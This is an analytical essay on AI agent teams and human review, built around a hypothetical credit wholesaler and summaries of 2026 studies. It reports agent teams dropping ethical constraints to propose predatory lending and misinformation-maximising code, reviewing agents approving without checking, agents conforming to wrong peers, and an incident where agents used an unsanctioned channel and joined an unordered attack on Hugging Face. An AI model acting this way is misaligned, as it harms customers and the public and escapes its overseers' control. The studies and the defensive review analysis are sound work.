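Specification failures start with the instructions. The coordinating agent might ask for "recent accounts" without giving a date and receive figures from two years ago. Misalignment between agents occurs when they fail to work together, such as when the risk agent asks whether the order is for £50,000 or £15,000 and nobody replies. In verification failures, the agents finish without checking the result properly. For instance, they might confirm that a credit report exists but not that it is about the right shop.

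*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) reports that most of the breakdowns Cemri and colleagues found were in the first two groups, and that too little supervision was a less common cause. If so, a firm whose agents keep failing should rewrite the instructions and the format of the reports before it adds another checker. But a vague instruction can mislead one agent as easily as several, and Cemri and colleagues' catalogue doesn't show how often a single agent would have failed at the same tasks.

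### Whether agents need a manager

Firms give human managers authority partly to settle disagreements and reject poor work. Two experiments from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether such authority also helps AI agents.

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents arranged like a company with a flat group, using three models and three sets of questions. In the company version, three "executives" planned the work and decided how much help it needed. A drafter then wrote an answer, usually with a reviewer and sometimes a specialist, and two more agents finalised it and checked the format. In the flat version, nearly all the same agents discussed the task as equals.

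The hierarchy scored higher than the flat team in seven of the nine comparisons and used 46–79% fewer tokens in all nine. Its largest advantages were on SQuAD 2.0, which asks questions about short passages, including some questions that the passage doesn't answer. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, the hierarchy scored 63.1 on this test, compared with 31.1 for the flat team.

Some of this improvement may come from how the answers are worded. On two of the three sets, the F1 score depends on how many words the answer shares with a reference answer. A ten-word answer that contains both words of a two-word reference scores only 0.33 out of 1. An agent whose job is to fit the final answer to the test could therefore raise the score without any better reasoning. The hierarchy won all six comparisons scored this way, but only one of three on MuSR, where an answer is either right or wrong. It also correctly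 said that a question had no answer for 19–37% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 0–3% for the flat team. That is a real benefit in a credit department, where "the file doesn't show this" is often the right reply.

The hierarchy also beat a single agent every time, but it used 4 to 22 times as many tokens, so these results don't give a value for Γ. One of the three sets tests multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts. According to its title, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found the opposite for this kind of reasoning when both sides had equal thinking budgets.

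Agachan and colleagues tested a much narrower kind of authority. Their teams, each with a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, wrote business reports about 43 gaming laptops using product details and customer reviews. In one version of the team, work could only move forward, and the manager could comment but not require changes. In the other, the manager could send work back for mandatory revision up to twice per report. Both versions used the same AI models in the same roles and wrote about every laptop, producing 86 reports.

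Five language models then scored the reports from 1 to 5. The teams without the power to send work back did slightly better on usefulness, by 4.72 to 4.62, and on clarity, where the gap was also about 0.1. The teams with that power used 51.5% more tokens. (Their manager also read all the work so far at each step, while the other manager read only the latest piece, so the two versions differed in a little more than authority.)

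The problem arose during revision. The writer's first draft was about as good as the other team's report on measures such as length and vocabulary. When the manager sent work back, the writer typically kept 88% of its draft and added cautious words such as "may" and "could". These teams' final reports contained 53% more of these words. A credit manager would learn less from "the shop may have experienced some payment delays" than from "the last payment was 19 days late".

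The harm was small, and people may not notice it. Two human readers compared 20 pairs of reports and preferred the forward-only teams' reports in 21 of 39 choices. One reader mostly favoured those reports and the other the revised ones. The five models that acted as judges had also written the reports, so they may share a bias against cautious prose that customers wouldn't have.

These two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues changed the planning, the number of agents, the flow of messages and the final check all at once, so their result can't show that authority caused the improvement. Agachan and colleagues isolated forced revision, but on a task where the manager mostly had only its own opinion to go on. Their conclusion that a manager should be able to send work back when it can verify something is sensible, but they didn't show it. They could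 check only the reports' lists of technical details against a record, and 85 of the 86 reports got those completely right, so a manager had almost nothing to correct.

For the wholesaler, the sensible rule is to let the coordinating agent return work for a definite fault, such as a missing bank statement or a total that doesn't add up. An instruction such as "Make the risk assessment more balanced" is likely to produce more hedging. This problem may be specific to AI workers, since Agachan and colleagues cite an experiment by Zohrehvand and others in which an AI manager improved the performance of human teams.

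### Adding collaborators to an agent

*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) tested whether an agent does better when it works with people who know the subject. The people in all 1,482 sessions were simulated by the same language model the agent ran on, DeepSeek V3.2, with instructions to behave like a data analyst or a researcher.

The teams answered 38 questions about archaeological data, such as when copper use first peaked. The agent alone scored 0.71 out of 1. With one simulated collaborator it scored 0.69 or 0.68, depending on which one, and with both it scored 0.63. The larger team exchanged more messages, but useful remarks didn't always influence the answer. In one session, the collaborator asked for broader evidence, but the agent kept to its own method and submitted a date about 2,600 years too late.

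Kotalwar and colleagues then had the teams write down, before starting, who knew what, who would do what, and what evidence the answer needed. The teams also chose which actions would require approval and from whom. With both the plan and the approvals, the team of three scored 0.76. It scored 0.69 with the written plan alone and 0.64 with approvals that the researchers had assigned in advance, so the two parts seem to work better together. A plan helps a team choose the right person to approve an action, and requiring approval makes it harder for the agent taking the action to ignore that person.

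Each of these scores has a standard error of about 0.05 or 0.06, so the rise from 0.63 to 0.76 is suggestive, while the difference between 0.76 and the lone agent's 0.71 could easily be chance. The experiment gives some reason to think that structure can undo the damage from adding collaborators, but not that the resulting team is better than one agent.

Real employees would differ from the simulated ones in ways that could help or hurt. They might know things the model doesn't, as a loan officer does after speaking to the owner. The simulated collaborators had no such knowledge, since they ran on the same model as the agent and differed only in their instructions. But the structure raised the number of messages per session from about 6 to 18. A language model can answer all of them at once, while an overloaded credit manager would probably start approving requests without reading them.

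## How errors and dropped constraints spread between agents

When agents divide a decision, they can lose a rule as easily as a fact. Suppose the wholesaler's finance director tells the coordinating agent to earn more from late-payment charges, but never to lend a shop more than it can repay. The coordinating agent asks one agent which shops pay the most in charges, another how much more each shop might order on credit, and a third to write letters offering higher limits. It leaves the rule out of all three instructions because none of the jobs seems to be about lending too much. The agents then produce a list of struggling shops, an estimate of how much more those shops would borrow, and a letter encouraging them to borrow more.

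Each agent did a harmless job well. A single agent asked plainly to push struggling shops further into debt might have refused. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members.

### Comparing a team with a single agent

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested how often something like this happens. They gave 12 tasks to teams of agents and to single agents running on the same model, mainly Claude Opus 4.1. In every task, harming somebody could improve the business result.

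Ten of the tasks went to an AI consultancy. A client asked for a plan. The team's managers, specialists and "interns" discussed it by email, and one agent wrote the proposal. The requests came from real cases in which US federal agencies acted against companies. For example, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans and mentioned that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who kept refinancing and paying late fees. (Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending.) The single agent received the same request and a list of the team's roles, and had to simulate their discussion before writing its own proposal.

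Seven language models then graded the proposals from 1 to 7, and the researchers rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. The business score used the criteria of a consulting competition, such as how specific the plan was and how much value it would create. The ethics score used eight criteria, including discrimination, privacy and personal security, to measure how well the proposal followed Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. A low ethics score means that a proposal departed from that document, not that it was unethical by every standard.

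The other two tasks went to a software team, where a project manager divided the work among coding agents that approved each other's code. One program had to recommend 50 news articles to attract as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Shen and colleagues ran the finished programs on new data and counted the views, costs, false stories and missed cases, so these scores didn't depend on a grader's opinion.

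With Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents, on average, in both settings. According to Shen and colleagues' summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on the bank's request, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes and offering them automatic refinancing.

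The business score makes the teams look better than they were, because "more effective" here mostly means more willing to give the client what it asked for. The criteria measured value over the next three months and penalised proposals that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one. A refusal was therefore bound to score badly, and a plan could score well even if it later cost the bank a huge settlement.

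### Refusals and the human check

Refusals could also have created the ethics gap, because they scored close to the maximum for ethics and single agents refused more often than teams. When some members of a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, so the agent writing the proposal rarely refused.

To test whether refusals explained the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams, Shen and colleagues removed every refusal from the consultancy results for Opus 4.1. The gap fell from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the original seven-point scale, so refusals explained only about 22% of it. The gap also appeared within individual scenarios. On a request to sell more painkillers, the single agents' proposals averaged 5.16 and the teams' averaged 3.42.

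Human raters reached a similar verdict. The researchers recruited them online to judge 74 of the consultancy proposals without knowing which system had written each one. The raters had to consider what would happen if a company carried out the plan, so cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the organisations an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. Without the 14 refusals, the averages were 0.38 and 0.70.

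The raters were not specialists in ethics or law, and only one person rated each proposal, so it is unclear how closely a second rater would have agreed. Their scores also correlated only moderately with the models' grades (a rank correlation of 0.57). Still, the raters and the models had different weaknesses, and both sets of scores showed a large gap.

### How the constraint went missing

The agents' messages suggest several ways a team loses a constraint. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as web searches or financial projections, did their work without mentioning them. Agents working alone, which were given the whole request, always discussed the ethics explicitly.

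Raising a concern often achieved little. Other agents ignored the emails, then dropped the sender from later ones. Sometimes they accepted the concern but reworked it so that the plan didn't have to change. In the bank's case, it became a "compliance documentation framework", which would help the bank justify its targeting to regulators but would not help the customers.

A team's documents can state a goal that its system doesn't follow. In one news program, one agent wrote a guide saying the system would minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher if they were likely to be misinformation. False stories made up 88% of the team's recommendations and 20% of a single agent's, although the client had asked for under 5%. This looks like a mistake rather than a decision to trade honesty for views. Some of the ethics gap between teams and single agents may therefore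 come from poor coordination, which in a harmless task would just produce a bad program.

The reviewing agents should have caught the error, but they tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In another run, an agent sent the ranking agent a proposed strategy that would maximise misinformation. The ranking agent had built a more balanced system, but it approved the proposal without pointing out the conflict.

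Shen and colleagues suggest that each agent assumes somebody else is responsible for the ethics, as a bystander may assume someone else has called an ambulance. This could make several reviewers worse than one. Suppose a careful reviewer catches a broken rule 80% of the time. Three careful reviewers with independent errors would all miss it in fewer than 1 case in 100. But if each looks carefully only half the time because two others are also checking, each catches it 40% of the time, and all three miss it in about 22% of cases, compared with 20% for one careful reviewer.

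This explanation is plausible but rests mostly on reading transcripts. To test it properly, researchers could tell some reviewers that they were the last check and others that more checks would follow, then compare how many errors each group caught. Reviewers can help in some layouts, since Kim and colleagues found that errors grew least in teams whose coordinating agent checked the work.

### How general the gap is

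Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows how much lower the teams scored than single agents on ethics, and how much higher they scored on business. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Business advantage, Opus 4.1 | Business advantage, Opus 4.5 |
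|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 | 0.550 | 0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 | 0.163 | 0.013 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.087 | 0.098 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, Opus 4.5 nearly removed the ethics gap between teams and single agents. Most of the teams' business advantage disappeared too, which supports the idea that the advantage came from willingness. In the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of both teams and single agents by 0.213, so the gap stayed the same. A team using Opus 4.5 scored about 0.07 higher for ethics than a single agent using Opus 4.1. A firm worried about misinformation would have gained more from upgrading the model than from replacing the team with a single agent.

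These are averages, and some individual results were much worse. On two consultancy tasks, about a car plant and an election, teams running on Opus 4.5 still occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores.

Claude Sonnet 4, like Opus 4.1, showed a large gap between teams and single agents, but OpenAI's GPT models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when working alone, so they had little room to fall in a team. GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format, and its teams did worse at business than single agents. The GPT models had not been trained on Claude's constitution, so Shen and colleagues also scored them against OpenAI's published specification. By that standard, teams and single agents differed in only some scenarios, such as the bank's.

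The researchers sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with and without a hierarchy, and found that the shape of the team had only small effects on ethics. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more. Adding even a few of them lowered the team's ethics score without a proportionate gain in business. In the software tasks, teams of two, four and eight agents running on Opus 4.1 all scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85 for ethics, compared with about 0.95 for a single agent, so most of the drop came from adding the second agent.

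An earlier workshop version, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, reported the pattern "across all settings". The later version's "can be" is more accurate. Every task contained a temptation, so the results don't show how often a team doing ordinary office work would drop an important constraint. Developers have released much stronger models since Opus 4.5, and teams running on those may not have the same problem.

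### Giving way to the other agents

An agent can also notice a problem and then change its mind because the others disagree. Psychologists call this conformity. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch showed that people sometimes give an obviously wrong answer when everyone else in the room has given it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) distinguishes informational conformity, in which a person assumes the others probably know better, from normative conformity, in which a person goes along with the group to be accepted.

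Deferring to others can be sensible. Suppose five credit agents are each right 80% of the time about whether a shop will pay, their errors are independent, and half of such shops pay. One agent expects payment and the other four expect default. Its own view favours payment by 4 to 1, but theirs together favour default by 256 to 1. The combined odds are 64 to 1 for default, so it should switch. But if the other four took their view from the same faulty credit report, they count as one opinion, and the odds are even. An agent that sees only four matching answers can't tell the two cases apart.

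Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, measured how an agent that makes the final decision responds to five advisers. They secretly instructed some of the advisers to argue for a wrong answer, and varied the number of these advisers, their capability, and the length and style of their arguments.

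The table shows the final agent's accuracy with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini (which reasons before answering). In the "ambiguous" questions, the text doesn't give enough information to tell who did something, so the right answer is "unknown" and any other answer relies on a racial stereotype.

| Wrong advisers out of five | GPT-4o, social science | GPT-4o, ambiguous questions | o4-mini, ambiguous questions |
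|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 73.5% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 66.0% | 88.2% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 54.5% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 41.5% | 23.7% | 27.8% |

One or two wrong advisers did little harm, but accuracy fell quickly once most of the advisers were wrong. GPT-4o scored 72.8% on the social science questions with no advisers. Consulting five honest advisers raised its score by about two points, while consulting five dishonest ones lowered it by 31.

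Wrong advisers were more misleading when they ran on a more capable model. In a test of whether a request needed an outside tool, a mid-sized Qwen2.5 model was right 39% of the time against three wrong advisers running on a smaller Qwen2.5 model, but only 9% of the time against three running on the same mid-sized model. Longer arguments were also more misleading. When a single adviser wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the mid-sized model's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points on questions whose text contained the answer. Adding claims of expertise or appeals to logic misled this model further on general-knowledge questions, but had little effect on the smaller one.

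Ko and colleagues did not test a remedy, but they found conditions that weakened the effect. The final agent did better when fewer than three advisers were wrong, when the wrong advisers were less capable or wrote briefly, and usually when the question's text stated the answer. With all five advisers wrong, o4-mini correctly answered 72% of the questions about race whose text stated the answer and 28% of the ambiguous ones.

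The experiment probably overstates how easily an agent gives in to others. The final agent's instructions were to choose an answer based on the other agents' responses and not to explain its reasons, so its accuracy fell partly because it followed instructions. The advisers were also lying, and most of the models are now old.

### Numbers, confidence and what an agent can check

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, questioned 23 open-weight models individually, then repeated the questions after telling them what other models had supposedly answered. When told that four others agreed on a wrong answer, the models switched to it on 22.8% of the general-knowledge questions they had first answered correctly, 54.8% of such hard science questions, and 71.0% of such questions that required recalling a fact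 without a list of options.

Some of the original answers were lucky guesses, which a model ought to give up easily, so Hussain and Nielbo looked only at answers that a model had kept when one other model disagreed. When four peers gave wrong answers, models still abandoned 14.7% of these answers on general knowledge and 34.4% on hard science.

The number of peers had more influence than their confidence. One wrong peer overturned 11.2% of correct general-knowledge answers, while four who simply stated their answer overturned 22.8%. That share fell to 18.6% when the four claimed to be certain and rose to 24.9% when they added a one-line reason. Ko and colleagues found that claims of expertise can help to mislead a model, which only partly fits these results. Their advisers also gave reasons, so a claim of expertise may add weight to an argument without being convincing by itself.

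Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. Models gave way mainly on subjects they knew poorly and on answers they couldn't work out, such as dates and numbers. At the wholesaler, an agent would probably hold firm on whether a column of figures adds up, but if it couldn't open the ledger, it would probably give way on the date of the shop's last missed payment.

Agents can also influence one another outside a test of facts. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages through an unsanctioned channel, and about 700 of them joined an attack that nobody had ordered on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published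 by the AI evaluation organisation METR. Peer influence was probably not the only cause, because many of these agents were also trying to pass the same kind of test.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

Telling an agent to stand its ground to prevent conformity may make it ignore colleagues who are right as well as those who are wrong. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measured both how often a model kept a right answer when its peers were wrong and how often it accepted a right answer after making a mistake.

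They tried six remedies. Five asked for an immediate answer, and each of those that made models significantly better at keeping right answers also made them significantly worse at accepting correction. Reflection, the strongest of the earlier methods, kept 7.9 more right answers in every 100 on general knowledge but accepted 15.3 fewer corrections in every 100. It would therefore help overall only if the agent was right and its peers wrong about twice as often as the reverse. In a competent team, unanimous peers should be right more often than the one agent that disagrees, so this remedy would usually do harm.

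The exception was telling the model to work through the question before answering. In general-knowledge subjects where models could reliably derive the answer, this helped them keep 7.2 more right answers in every 100 and make 9.6 more corrections. Working through the question gave the model new evidence, whereas the other instructions only changed how much weight it gave its peers. On hard science and factual recall, where the models' own reasoning was less reliable, it had the same trade-off as the other instructions. That may be why reasoning didn't protect o4-mini on Ko and colleagues' ambiguous questions, although the instructions in that study also differed.

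*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that how readily a model follows a wrong majority depends partly on whether it belongs to the same group as its peers. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of this effect of group membership. Giving the peers safety credentials changed how much the model conformed but didn't stop it from conforming.

A correct dissenter also helped. When one peer gave the right answer and the rest agreed on a wrong one, the models in Hussain and Nielbo's study switched to the wrong answer on 15.3% of general-knowledge questions instead of 22.8%, and on 54.9% of factual-recall questions instead of 71.0%. The benefit seems to come from what the dissenter says rather than from the lack of unanimity. So an agent that the wholesaler told to object to everything would be much less useful than one that could open the ledger and quote the missed payment.

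There is less evidence on how to stop a team from dropping a constraint. Shen and colleagues found that changing the model worked in two of the three settings they tested. They also report that simple review did not close the gap, but give no figures. They leave dedicated monitoring agents and organisation-wide constraints to future work.

The wholesaler could copy the finance director's rule into every agent's instructions. It could also have one agent compare the final letters with her original request, without reading the discussion that produced them. That agent would see the whole problem, as the single agents did, and would have no record of how many other agents had already approved. Where the rule is precise enough, an ordinary program could enforce it, for instance by blocking any credit increase for a shop that has missed two payments.

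None of these studies tested that combination, but the wholesaler could do so with a small experiment. It could invent 50 requests, half of which invite the agents to break a rule, and give them all to a single agent, to the team, and to the team with the added checks. The harmless half would show whether a team avoids breaking rules only because it refuses everything.

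## What human judgement and review add

The checks described so far can establish whether an answer is right or whether an agent has kept to a rule, but the wholesaler still has to decide what to aim for. Even if a model accurately estimates how likely a shop is to default, somebody has to decide whether the risk is worth taking.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, call these two parts of a decision prediction and judgement. Prediction uses known information to estimate something unknown, such as whether a shop will pay. Judgement means working out how much each possible outcome matters. In their notation, the decision-maker picks the action x that maximises

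∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ|s).

Here θ is the true state (the shop makes money or fails), and F(θ|s) gives the probability of each state after the prediction s. The payoff from action x in state θ is u(x, θ). Agrawal and colleagues assume that working out u takes time and effort, whereas standard decision theory treats u as known.

### One risk, different answers

Suppose the model estimates a 10% risk that the shop will default. Let G be what the wholesaler gains by supplying a shop that pays, and L what it loses by supplying one that defaults. The wholesaler should approve the order if 0.9 × G is more than 0.1 × L. In general, it should approve when the risk is below G/(G + L).

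| What the wholesaler counts | G | L | Expected gain from approving | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This order only | £5,000 | £50,000 | −£500 | 9.1% |
| Also the profit on later orders from a customer it keeps | £8,000 | £50,000 | £2,200 | 13.8% |
| Also the harm a bad debt would do to its own borrowing | £8,000 | £80,000 | −£800 | 9.1% |

The prediction is the same in every row, yet the right answer goes from refusal to approval and back. (Later orders count only if the shop pays, because a shop that fails won't be a customer either way.)

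Two managers who used the first two rows would disagree only about shops with risks between 9.1% and 13.8%. If a model could tell for certain which shops would pay, the managers would have nothing to disagree about. Agrawal and colleagues make the same point about card fraud. A bank that knows a purchase is genuine approves it, and has to weigh the cost of each mistake only when it is unsure.

But in their formal model, prediction has no value without any judgement. The decision-maker doesn't know which states make a risky action worthwhile, so learning the state doesn't help her, and she chooses the safe action. For example, a forecast that a shop will pay three weeks late is no use until someone has worked out whether an order paid three weeks late is still profitable. They conclude that prediction and judgement each make the other more valuable, as long as judgement isn't too difficult.

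### Whether a program can learn the values

In 2019, Agrawal and colleagues reasonably assumed that only people could supply judgement, because AI had almost no way to infer what people valued. That assumption is now too strong, because developers routinely train language models on people's choices between two answers to predict which answer people will prefer.

A credit manager's values may be even easier to infer. If she approves shops with a default risk of up to 12% and refuses the rest, she is treating a bad debt as about 7.3 times (0.88/0.12) as important as the gain from a good order. A program could apply that ratio to every order, probably more consistently than she does.

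The inference goes wrong when something else explains her choices. Suppose she refuses a shop that the model rates at 6%. She may be more cautious than usual, may have heard that the owner is losing his lease, or may dislike him. If the program wrongly attributes the refusal to caution, it will become too strict with every other shop. Her past choices also can't reflect very recent changes. If the bank has just halved the wholesaler's overdraft, a bad debt will do more damage than before, but they won't show how much more.

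The firm could write its values down instead. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) argue that companies mostly record past events and procedures, and neglect the rules for what an AI may do and the definitions of the terms it uses. Documents also tend to leave out the reasons for a decision. Marx and colleagues would let AI inspect the paint on car parts, a routine job with a clear goal where mistakes do little harm, but would keep people involved in choosing a factory site. The distinction seems sensible, but this is a position paper that offers two illustrations and no test.

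The wholesaler could easily write the rule "count a bad debt as ten times the profit on a good order", but people would still have to choose that ratio and revise it when conditions change. The sales director may care more about lost customers than the finance director does, and even if a program predicted their compromise, they would still have to agree to it. But setting these values might take a few people a few days a year, so the need to set them doesn't explain why anyone should review individual orders. The usual reason to review orders is to catch mistakes.

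### How well people override machines

Reviewers override a machine when they replace its choice with their own. This helps only if they are right more often than the machine on the cases they change, and two well-known studies of real decisions suggest that they often aren't.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. When choosing from similar applicants, managers who overrode the test's recommendations more often hired people who left sooner. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better.

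Some of these overrides may reflect different values instead of bad predictions. A hiring manager might choose somebody who is pleasant to customers despite expecting them to leave sooner. Still, the spread among the judges suggests that a firm should measure each reviewer separately, because an average would hide the few whose overrides are useful.

The opposite mistake is overreliance, where the reviewer accepts an answer she should have changed. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Those who received sound advice scored about 85%, while those who received deliberately wrong advice on three of the cases scored about 73%. So the training did not fully protect them, although the trial was small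 and the advice was wrong unusually often.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger test. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks a person before it runs a command. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced the text of one such request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a program checks the commands instead, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

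Anthropic published this result to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own code. The post also doesn't give the share of harmless commands that auto mode blocks, which matters because a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be obvious.

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16.

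People seem to look harder at some requests than at others. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic. Users presumably reject many plans as a matter of taste. But reviewing a plan is a better use of a user's attention than reviewing one more command after dozens of others, because a plan covers many actions at once and she knows better than the agent what she wants from it.

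### When a reviewer helps

The wholesaler's credit manager is most useful when she has information that the model lacks, as the loan officers in Chen and colleagues' study did. If she sees only the model's summary, she can check little more than whether it is internally consistent.

She also needs time to use what she knows, and she needs her own view. She could form one by writing down the credit limit she would set before she sees the model's. This takes longer than reading a recommendation, so the wholesaler might ask for it only on large orders.

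Finally, she has to be able to refuse without much trouble. If approval takes one click, but refusal takes a written explanation and brings a call from the sales director, she will let doubtful orders through. Her formal authority then has little effect, even where the law requires somebody to hold it.

A firm can test whether human review has any effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting serious errors, as Yin and colleagues propose, and blocking them before they take effect. If reviewers approve the planted errors too, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy gives it. The planted errors matter most because an approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are catching bad requests, and approving 97% of requests would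 be right if the other 3% were bad.

### The arithmetic of review capacity

Suppose the wholesaler grows until its agents make 2,000 credit decisions a day, and a proper review takes five minutes. Reviewing every decision would take about 167 hours a day, or about 21 people working eight hours each. Two people could review them all only by spending about 29 seconds on each decision.

If software flags the most doubtful 10% of orders, two people can spend nearly the full five minutes on each. If 60 of the day's decisions are wrong and the flags pick out 70% of them, 42 reach a reviewer. If the reviewers correct half of those, they fix 21 and approve the other 21. The 18 that were not flagged pass without review, so 39 wrong decisions go through in total.

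Reviewing every decision would catch more errors, but it would also give reviewers more chances to make correct decisions wrong. The table assumes that reviewers correct half of the errors they see and wrongly change 5% of the correct decisions.

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Original errors that pass | Good decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Review the flagged 10% | 2 | 39 | 8 |
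| Review everything | 21 | 30 | 97 |

If all mistakes count equally, reviewing every order is worse than reviewing none. But if the original errors are all bad orders that the agents approved, and a bad debt costs ten times as much as a lost good order, reviewing every order is much better than reviewing none. It is then about as good as reviewing only the flagged 10%, so the extra 19 people bring the wholesaler no real benefit.

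The wholesaler would do better to spend more review time on the flagged orders. If four people took ten minutes over each one and corrected 90% of the errors, 22 errors would get through. Improving the flags to pick out 90% of errors, while keeping the original two reviewers, would let 33 through. If the flags depend on the model's uncertainty, reviewers will also never see the mistakes that the model makes confidently.

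### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company that ran short of reviewers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before they take effect.

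The researchers studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The researchers compared developers before and after they adopted AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that AI itself multiplied the number of pull requests by about 1.46.

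The number of changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of changes that received a review with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

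There were so many more changes that people still commented on more of them than before, perhaps two-thirds more. But if the two sets of figures start from similar dates, the number that no person reviewed must have risen about ninefold. An approval without comments is harder to interpret, because a careful reviewer may have nothing to say.

Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with AI-written changes. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month and found that AI-written ones were just as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-written changes drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval. By the end, though, AI was writing about 90% of all changes, so most unreviewed changes must have been AI-written.

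The obvious signs of quality did not get worse. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This may mean that the lost reviews had caught few serious faults, or that the AI reviewers caught as many. It may also be too early to tell, because these measures miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not cap spending on it, so other companies may not see the same gains.

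Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so part of it reflects who uses AI most heavily. Among the contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate was already only about 50% before AI agents were in use, and it then fell below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that most changes made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review, and that changes from developers with little ownership of the code got less scrutiny than those from core members.

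### Alternatives to approving every action

People who use agents a lot tend to stop approving each action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages.

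Anthropic concludes that experienced users now monitor the agent actively instead of approving each action. That is plausible, but interruptions would probably have risen even without more active monitoring, because users who have turned approvals off can no longer refuse an action and can object during the work only by interrupting. Few of the common reasons for interrupting had to do with danger. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

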